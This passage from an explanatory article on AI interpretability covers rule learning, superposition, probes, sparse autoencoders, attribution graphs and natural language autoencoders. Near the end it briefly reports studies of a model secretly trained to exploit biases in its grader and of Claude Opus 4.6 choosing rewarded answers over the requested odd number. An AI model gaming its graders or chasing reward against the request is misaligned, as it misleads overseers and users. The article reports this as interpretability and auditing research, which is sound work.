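The second limit is the mental effort of using the rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a computer would process while running the program. They expect the rule to help only if this count is lower than the count for solving the problem with just the basic rules of the game. For example, a player can win noughts and crosses in two moves by making a move that no reply can stop from leading to a win. Checking this directly means going through the opponent's replies. A shortcut is to count "pairs", lines with two of a player's marks and an empty square. If a move gives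 the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, the player can win because the opponent can block only one pair.

The researchers supplied the system with the concept of a pair. They also cannot use the learning limit to predict which rules a new audience will find too complex without first measuring how many clauses those people can understand, because the limit depends on that number.

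*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people learned better when concepts were taught in order of increasing complexity. The same ILP rules could therefore affect people differently depending on what they had learned before.

### Readable rules whose weighted sum is hard to read

Some newer systems learn logical rules with methods from neural networks. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, compared their own system, the Neural Logic Network (NLN), with an earlier one, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL). Both have units that compute AND and OR, so a person can read each unit as a rule. In the NLN, any one of several rules is enough to put a case in a class. The RRL has an extra final layer that weights each rule and adds up the results.

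One task was to decide from a finished game of noughts and crosses whether X had won. A complete answer needs eight rules, one for each row, column and diagonal, and the NLN found exactly these. The RRL was just as accurate but used about 314 rules, averaging two conditions each. A rule about two squares can't establish that X has three in a row, so most of the RRL's rules mean little until the last layer combines them. Perreault and colleagues suggest that the RRL's real decision rules are in this layer's "distributed representation", which is much harder to interpret.

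They also tested both systems on the endgame that Shapiro had studied, using his attributes. The table gives the average number of rules each system learned and its F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases it finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| Task | NLN: F1 score (%) | NLN: rules | RRL: F1 score (%) | RRL: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 313.6 |
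| Shapiro's chess endgame | 99.31 | 9.2 | 99.47 | 461.8 |
| Income, from census data | 65.38 | 69.2 | 80.31 | 2,855.2 |
| Balance scale | 57.54 | 94.2 | 73.86 | 691.6 |

In the first two tasks, hundreds of extra rules barely improved accuracy. In the other two, the shorter rule sets were much less accurate and still not easy to read. The NLN's 69 income rules averaged more than 22 conditions each.

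The balance scale also shows that the choice of rule language matters. A person can predict which side will go down by multiplying weight by distance on each side and comparing the products. The NLN has no multiplication, so it would have to list all 625 possible cases to represent this rule exactly.

A weighted sum can also be readable. On a small data set about kidney disease, Perreault and colleagues merged several RRL models and reduced the result to 13 rules, most of them a single risk factor with a weight. A doctor could use these rules as a scoring chart, although this takes some arithmetic for each patient. The merged NLN had only four rules, three that combined several factors and one that was diabetes alone. Both merged models classified all 400 cases correctly, and Perreault and colleagues thought each provided useful information.

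A short, accurate set of rules may be only one of several such sets. In an early test, the NLN learned that X wins if a diagonal contains no O. This is always right for a finished game, even if X has not filled the diagonal. O cannot have won, because any line of three Os would cross the diagonal. The game cannot be a draw either, because a draw needs a full board, on which X would have filled the diagonal and won. But a person who read this rule would learn a different rule from the usual one.

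Perreault and colleagues judged interpretability by the number and size of the rules. These counts clearly distinguish a program with eight rules from one with 314, but the "ancestor" experiment suggests they are less informative when both programs are small.

### Learning rules for people to study

In *Information Lattice Learning*, Yu, Evans and Varshney (2023) set out to explain data to people rather than to classify new cases. Their method looks for a few simple rules, each a deliberately coarse summary of the data, and puts simplicity ahead of exact reconstruction.

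One example uses data on how often the soprano and bass sing each two-note chord in chorales by Bach. The method can group the chords by which voice is higher and count the occurrences in each group. The soprano is higher in nearly all of them, which gives the rule that the soprano sings higher than the bass. Another grouping treats notes an octave apart as the same and shows that the soprano mostly keeps to the notes of one scale.

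The method chooses each new rule by reconstructing the data from the rules it already has, spreading the frequencies evenly within each group. It then looks for the grouping in which the reconstruction differs most from the real data, and adds that as the next rule. A person can limit how complex the rules can be. The possible groupings come from basic operations, such as sorting and taking remainders, so each rule has a label describing how the method formed its groups.

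Yu and colleagues applied a version of the method to 370 four-part chorales and compared the results with a university music theory syllabus of 75 topics. They set aside seven topics that required information missing from the data, such as accents. The rules covered 45 of the remaining 68, or 66%.

They then gave 25 of the learned rules to a class of 23 students of computer science and music, who had never seen rules in this format. The students had two weeks to explain in musical terms what each rule showed. Five did not do the assignment, and most of the other 18 could interpret most of the rules.

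This is weaker evidence of teaching than the chemistry experiment. Every rule matched at least one concept from standard music theory, so students could look for ideas they already knew. They could also propose more acceptable keywords for the marking scheme after handing in their answers. The assignment tested whether they could name what a rule described, but not whether they could use it to predict new chords. Many of the lost marks came from students who confused the probability of a chord given the previous chord with the probability of the previous chord given the current one. A student who made this mistake could have named both chords correctly and still predicted the wrong one.

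## How does a neural network spread a concept across many numbers?

The RRL's rules were easier to read than their weighted sum. In an ordinary neural network, even the individual parts can be hard to read, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. To find out what a unit responds to, they can adjust an image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses one unit of an image classifier for which three such searches produced pictures resembling cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

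Sometimes a concept is spread across many units only because of the choice of axes. A unit's activation is one coordinate of its layer's vector. A programmer could rotate every embedding vector in a language model and adjust the next weights to match, and the model would behave exactly as before, although every coordinate would now be a mix of the old ones. The other causes involve the benefits a network gets from sharing units between concepts.

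### The case for sharing units

Hinton and colleagues also argued that distributed representation makes it easier for a network to add new concepts. To add one, a local code needs a spare unit that already has the right connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit connects to a particular set of six is one in a million. A distributed code can instead create a new pattern over existing units by slightly changing many weights. The same process can gradually split one concept into two.

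Another argument concerns precision. Suppose a network has to record where a dot is, and each unit turns on when the dot falls within that unit's circular zone. Small zones seem more exact, but large, overlapping zones work better. Each active unit then reveals less, but the dot must lie where all the active zones overlap, and that area is small. With *n* units, zones of radius *r* and *k* dimensions to record, the accuracy is proportional to

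n × rᵏ⁻¹

Hinton and colleagues give the example of an edge in three-dimensional space that points in a certain direction and stops at a certain place. They count six dimensions for it, so doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

This "coarse coding" has two limits. If many dots are present at once, most units are on and the pattern no longer shows where the dots are. And because neighbouring positions activate nearly the same units, coarse coding helps only if those positions should have similar effects on the rest of the network.

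### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that the term "distributed representation" covers two different strategies. Composition describes a thing by features that combine freely, as in the code with four units for colours and four for shapes. This helps readers, because a hundred labels are enough to describe objects with ten properties and ten possible values for each, even though such objects come in ten billion varieties. Superposition represents more features than there are dimensions by letting their patterns overlap.

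Writers often credit distributed codes both with generalising to similar cases and with storing more features than units. Olah points out that the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition. A network has to trade one against the other because both use the same limited set of activation patterns. For example, four on-off units have 16 possible patterns. If they store four features that can occur in any combination, those combinations use all 16. If the things to store never occur together, the same patterns can stand for 16 different things.

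When a code composes objects from separate colour and shape units, a red circle next to a blue square turns on the same four units as a red square next to a blue circle. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem, because the code does not record which colour goes with which shape. A purely local code, with one unit per combination, avoids it.

A network can mix the strategies because most features are sparse, meaning they are usually absent. Few texts mention both Bach and tetracycline, so a code can reuse the patterns it would otherwise need for such rare combinations.

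### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows how this works. Two units have to store three features, so each feature gets a direction in the plane, an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network multiplies each active feature's arrow by the feature's strength and adds the results to get the activations of the two units. To read a feature back, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the two products. If the total is negative, the network sets it to zero, an operation called ReLU.

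| Active at strength 1 | Activations of the two units | Readouts for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the overlap gives the other two features negative readouts, which ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers feature 1 exactly. When two features are active, the network identifies the right ones but at half their strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the output is the same as if none were. Someone watching only the first unit would see it respond to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the other two.

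Whether this is a good trade depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is on at strength 1 with probability *p*, independently of the others, and off otherwise. There is no error with one active feature or none. With two, the squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and with three it is 3. The average error is therefore

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a unit each and drop the third. The best fixed guess for the missing feature is its average, *p*, which gives an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). This equals the error from sharing when *p* is one third. Sharing makes the error about 65 times smaller if each feature is on 1% of the time, but more than doubles it if each is on half the time.

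Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements without help. Their small networks had to compress a list of features *x* and then reconstruct it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where each column of W is one feature's direction and b is an adjustable offset. With five features and two units, networks trained on dense data stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. On sparse data they stored more, and five equally important features formed a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Larger versions, with 400 features and 30 units, grouped features into opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, although Elhage and colleagues suspected that shapes this neat were partly peculiar to their toy model.

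A two-dimensional space has room for only a few directions that are almost at right angles to each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features a layer can store and read back can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions, provided only a few features are active at once.

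### Does this happen in real language models?

Researchers can be certain that the toy networks use superposition because the experimenters chose the features. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in these models a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that activations alone are not enough to determine whether a layer holds more features than dimensions. The answer also depends on which features the researcher lists, how much error they tolerate and what kind of decoder they use to read the features.

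The survey does cite suggestive evidence of such spreading. When researchers disabled a single unit that responds to a text's context, the prediction error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model relied less on that unit, which may be because it spread the information more widely or because it had spare copies of it.

The toy experiments also mostly used features that occur independently, whereas some words in real texts tend to appear together. Hinton and colleagues had noted that overlap causes harmful interference between unrelated items but useful generalisation between related ones. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words appear together in internet text. They found that the standard account, in which networks only minimise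 interference, was incomplete for such data. Features in their networks could form circles and clusters of related meaning, as they do in real language models.

### Three claims about features

Explanations of superposition usually combine three claims, which can be true or false separately:

- A network works by representing features, so whatever it knows corresponds to some internal state.
- Each feature is a direction in the space of activations.
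- Each feature has a meaning that a person can grasp.

Researchers have called the strongest combination of these claims the "strong feature hypothesis". If it were true, a complete list of labeled directions would explain the whole network.

The first claim fails if a system has knowledge without a state that represents it. A chess program such as AlphaZero can choose one move over another because it has searched many possible continuations. It has a state that represents the chosen move but may have none that represents the reason for the choice, even if its evaluations of individual positions are readable directions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called knowledge without such a state tacit and argued that every system needs some of it. An internal copy of the chessboard does not explain how the program chooses a move, because the program still needs a way to choose a move on the copy.

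The second claim can be false even when the others are true. In the code that gives each of sixteen coloured shapes its own pattern over four units, a person can label every pattern, but in general no direction corresponds to a colour or a shape.

A hypothetical network could use one direction to count how many times it has repeated some internal step. That direction would represent a feature, but a person who looked only at the texts that activate it might never discover what it means, because its meaning depends on the procedure that uses the count.

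There is good evidence for a weaker version of the second claim, that *many* features are directions. In some models, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". But even directions that work well may keep their meaning only within limits. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues point out that if a direction had a fixed meaning, lengthening the vector should only strengthen that meaning. Because units have thresholds, however, a longer vector can switch later units on or off. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to "cheetah". They proposed interpreting regions of the space within which the same later units stay on. Yet most of the directions they found in a small language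 model did seem to have a single meaning, so their results suggest correcting the second claim rather than abandoning it.

### Days, months and numbers

Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. If Monday is at angle 0, day number *a* after Monday is at

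(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

Neither coordinate alone identifies a day. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same first coordinate, 0.62. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be separable in this sense, but the two coordinates of the weekday circle are not. The circle conflicts with the idea that every feature is a single direction. Because it lies in a plane, though, it does not conflict with the broader idea that activations are sums of simple parts.

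Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and moving the internal point for the day to another place on the circle. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a neat representation does not guarantee that the model can use it.

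*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about dates by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60% of cases, the model then output the sum they had predicted, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month.

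The model represents the sum separately, on several circles at once. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, and a circle with period 2 separates odd from even. Circles with longer periods distinguish 4 from 14. Just 28 units in one layer carry out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. So although the month circle holds the month in the question, a person who used it to predict how the model calculates would be wrong.

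The space between the points can also mislead a reader, because the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday need not represent Monday night. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the point towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

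Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days did not produce points in the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the point moved towards the centre but stayed in line with one of the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, though they do not regard the arrangement itself as an illusion.

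Weekdays are discrete, so other concepts may behave differently. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters along a curve when it breaks text into lines of fixed width. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations along similar curves for colour and temperature changes a model's answers smoothly. Smooth changes may not prove that the points in between have a meaning. Gupta and colleagues also saw them when they moved the weekday point in a late layer, close to the output, but saw sudden jumps when they moved it in an early layer.

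### Human and non-human concepts

Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, but doubts that they store each one in a single unit. He says that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing it alters how the concept contributes to the prediction.

Much of the evidence for single units does badly on both conditions. One well-known study compared the image regions that activated a unit with the regions that people had labelled with a concept. It counted a match if the overlap was at least 4% of the two regions' combined area, and even its best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up, removing units that matched a class lowered accuracy on that class by only about 8% on average, although one case reached 50%. Freiesleben infers that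 removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. That may not follow, because when several units carry the same information, removing some of them can have little effect until all are removed. The argument also applies only to single units, so a direction or a circle might still meet both conditions, as the weekday circle seems to.

Freiesleben also concludes that networks learn concepts that people do not use. A classifier can recognise sweaters by a fine texture typical of them, even though people rely on shape and folds. Such a texture is a reliable clue, even in new pictures. It may also help explain why noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones. They are hard to look for because a common way to find a concept in a network starts with examples that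 people have already sorted by that concept.

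## How do researchers turn network activations into readable parts?

The simplest tool for finding a concept in a network is a probe, such as the classifier that could detect "red" in the code for coloured shapes. To find out whether a layer records that a sentence is in the past tense, a researcher runs many sentences through the network, stores the activation vector *x* that each one produces, and marks it as past or not past. The probe turns *x* into a number between 0 and 1:

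p = σ(w · x + c)

Here *w* holds one weight for each unit, *c* is an offset, and σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *c*, without changing the network, until *p* is near 1 for past-tense sentences and near 0 for others. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the layer contains information about tense.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* compares probes to thermometers inserted into a network's layers. A probe can only find concepts that somebody has thought to label. Researchers test whether the network uses what a probe detects by changing the activations and watching the output.

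### Copying an activation from one run into another

Suppose a network solves the ABA/ABB word puzzle with two units in its middle layer. Unit 1 turns on for ABB. Unit 2 turns on if the first word has a capital letter, but every weight leading out of it is zero.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog cat cat, sun sky | 1 | 1 | sky |
| dog cat dog, sun sky | 0 | 0 | sun |

Probes would detect the pattern and the capital letter equally well. To find out which one the network uses, a researcher can run the second input, replace one unit's activation with its value from the first run, and compute the later layers from there. Copying unit 1's value changes the answer to "sky", while copying unit 2's has no effect, so the network does not use the capital letter.

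This technique, activation patching, is one kind of causal intervention. Li and Webb's swap of ABA for ABB was another. Patching copies chosen activations from one run into another and measures the change in the output. It does not show what the copied activations represent, so the researcher has to choose inputs that differ in only one relevant way. A lack of change can also mislead if other parts of the network hold the same information, as may be true of the airplane units.

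### Sparse autoencoders

Probing and patching both start with a guess about what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to produce a list of candidate features without one. It is a second, smaller network that takes in activation vectors from one layer and learns to rewrite each as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

- code: h = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)
- reconstruction: x̂ = W_d h + b
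- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

The code *h* has one number for each dictionary entry, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of W_d is one entry's direction, so W_d *h* is the sum of the active directions, each weighted by its value in *h*. The offset *b* is a baseline that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and b_e shifts the threshold at which each entry turns on. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity in the code, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers also fix the length of the columns of W_d, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking *h* and lengthening the columns.

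In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Each dictionary had 73,728 entries, or 32 for each dimension of the layer, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

A low value of this loss does not guarantee that the dictionary's entries match the network's own features. In the last section's example, two units stored three features. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the units' activations are (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary of the three true directions reproduces these activations exactly with the code (1, 1, 0), at a penalty of 2λ. A fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would reproduce them alone, at a penalty of λ. If the pair is common, giving it its own entry can therefore lower the loss, and a reader may mistake the pair for a single feature.

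Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of those directions. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries, and scored reconstruction by the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average.

When all features were equally common, an autoencoder called TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest code entries, recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one found only three. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common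 ones. The method can therefore work, but researchers cannot tell from reconstruction scores alone whether it has.

Dictionaries trained on real models also differ from one another. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Leask and colleagues concluded that the method does not find canonical units, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. A dictionary is therefore better understood as one possible description of a layer than as a list of its contents.

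### Writing and scoring labels

A dictionary entry starts out as a direction with a number but no descriptive name, much like the invented predicate p1. To name it, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes down what those texts have in common. Language models name most entries because there are too many for people to name by hand.

A second language model then tests the label. It sees the label and some new text, and predicts where the entry will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to do this:

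- In simulation, the model predicts how active the entry is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the entry.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks show where the entry was active.

Simulation takes the most computation. Korznikov and colleagues used a version of detection with 50 passages that activated the entry and 50 that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Labels for their best autoencoders averaged 0.90.

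A wrong label can still score high. An entry that responds to accented letters might get the label "French text", which would predict its activity well until the test included Spanish text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the test cannot distinguish what an entry represents from something that correlates with it. The test also doesn't show how the entry affects the model's output.

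### Features in random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether label scores fall when a network has learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. Scores came close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

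One explanation is that text is already sparse, and a random network passes some of this structure on. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, an entry can respond to that word, and "responds to this word" is an easy label to get right. In trained networks, however, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. The label scores missed this difference, although they separated trained from random networks more clearly in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing against random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

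Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each dictionary direction started at random and could move no more than about 37 degrees during training. This version explained 79% of the variance and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 85% and 0.90 for full training.

It also matched or outperformed the fully trained autoencoder on a test of editing facts. In this test, researchers replace some of the code for "Paris" with values from the code for "Tokyo". A perfect edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

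This baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions can turn by 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 1 means they point the same way. A turn of 37 degrees can bring a direction to a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58%, and the editing score fell from at least 0.72 to about 0.6. But the frozen and trained dictionaries both scored 0.70 when a classifier had to detect a concept from a single entry, since with so many entries, some will match a concept by chance.

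Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders also underperformed on practical tasks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still calls the method a valuable tool and reports work on a new version. Korznikov and colleagues present their own results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders rather than a verdict on the idea. They suggest that new designs should have to beat the random baselines by a wide margin.

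### From features to circuits

Researchers use circuits and attribution graphs to explain how one feature leads to another, which a list of features does not show. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together perform a task, and an attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to the answer on one prompt. To draw an attribution graph, researchers first train a replacement for the network's MLPs, called a "cross-layer transcoder". It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that each of its features reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is roughly the first feature's activity multiplied by the estimated effect that a small change in that activity would have on the second feature.

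Šekrst and Geld describe an example from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

The features in the graph belong to the replacement model, which may not work the way the original does. But Šekrst and Geld note that the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so the intervention was a partly independent test of the explanation. They also say that each graph takes a lot of human work.

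*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, using a small logical network whose true circuit was known, that the transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. In the Dallas case, the graph would have arrows going straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", with no "Texas" in between. This failure hides intermediate steps, so it casts more doubt on graphs that show a shortcut than on graphs that show a chain. Nobody knows how often it happens in large models, because their true circuits are unknown.

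Attribution graphs also do not fully explain why attention heads draw on the positions they do, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The connections between features are too noisy to interpret across all text at once, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the tool used to analyze it. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit had so few connections that a person could follow them.

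For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. They fixed as many parts of the model as possible at their average activation, so that those parts no longer responded to the input. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections and works in two steps:

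- One unit in an early layer is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
- A later attention head uses the first unit as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second as its value, to copy the type of mark to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list of numbers with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. From this, Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the model made the predicted mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

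*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication on three language tasks, which found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two tasks and mixed results on the third. But the search could also find circuits that the original model did not use. When the researchers changed the task to nonsense, making "when" the correct continuation after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, the search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about ten parts.

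In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second person and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits it found did this, and they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have worked differently.

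The replication attributes the problem to the search rather than the sparse training. It also switched parts off by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. As an additional check, Gao and colleagues removed a circuit's parts from the full model, which severely harmed the model's performance. Their bracket prediction also held in the full model, so a faulty search cannot explain that result. In a comment on the replication, another researcher suggested keeping a circuit only if it still works when random or deliberately difficult subsets of the other parts are switched off.

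In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

The researchers then tested each rule on new text. A rule passed if putting the weight back only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and putting it back everywhere else undid at most 25%. This is a stricter test than predicting activity because it measures the weight's effect on the output. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore still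 lack a short description.

The main obstacles are computing power and labor. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best systems. They also needed about a day of a researcher's time to explain each circuit by hand. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

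### Describing activations in plain language

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. Early versions learned from activations paired with correct descriptions. In *Neurons to Words* (2025), Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger trained one to list the lines, corners and other shapes in an image from the first-layer activations of a network that recognises handwritten digits. They had correct descriptions to train on because they had generated most of the images and knew which shapes were in them. Nobody has such descriptions for most of what a language model represents.

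*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to train a language model to explain activations in text without reference explanations. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only these passages and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

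Untrained copies write nonsense, so both copies first train on another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a given text. By the end of training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The descriptions have helped researchers trace a model's behavior to its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user, even before anything in the text suggested one. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

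They also tested descriptions by editing them. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned the original and edited versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it did not simply push the model towards a word. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but say it could represent the instructions rather than the model's belief about them.

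In another test, AI agents had to work out why a model was behaving strangely. Its developers had secretly trained it to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. Agents with the new tool could find the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, when agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, a plain text search worked well and the new tool added nothing.

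The descriptions also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about details were. It also reports an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the practice descriptions were deliberately false. After full training, 99.3% of the claims were implausible, yet the reconstructions explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% with normal practice descriptions. Even with normal practice descriptions, only 7.6% of claims were plausible after full training, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

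One possible reason is that descriptions usually quote the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a more general reason. If the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the score would not change, but the descriptions would mislead every reader. A reconstruction score therefore cannot prove that a description is true.

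Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the false claims in the descriptions and advise readers to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur over several words, and check important findings with another method. For example, Opus 4.6 once reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged calculator returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

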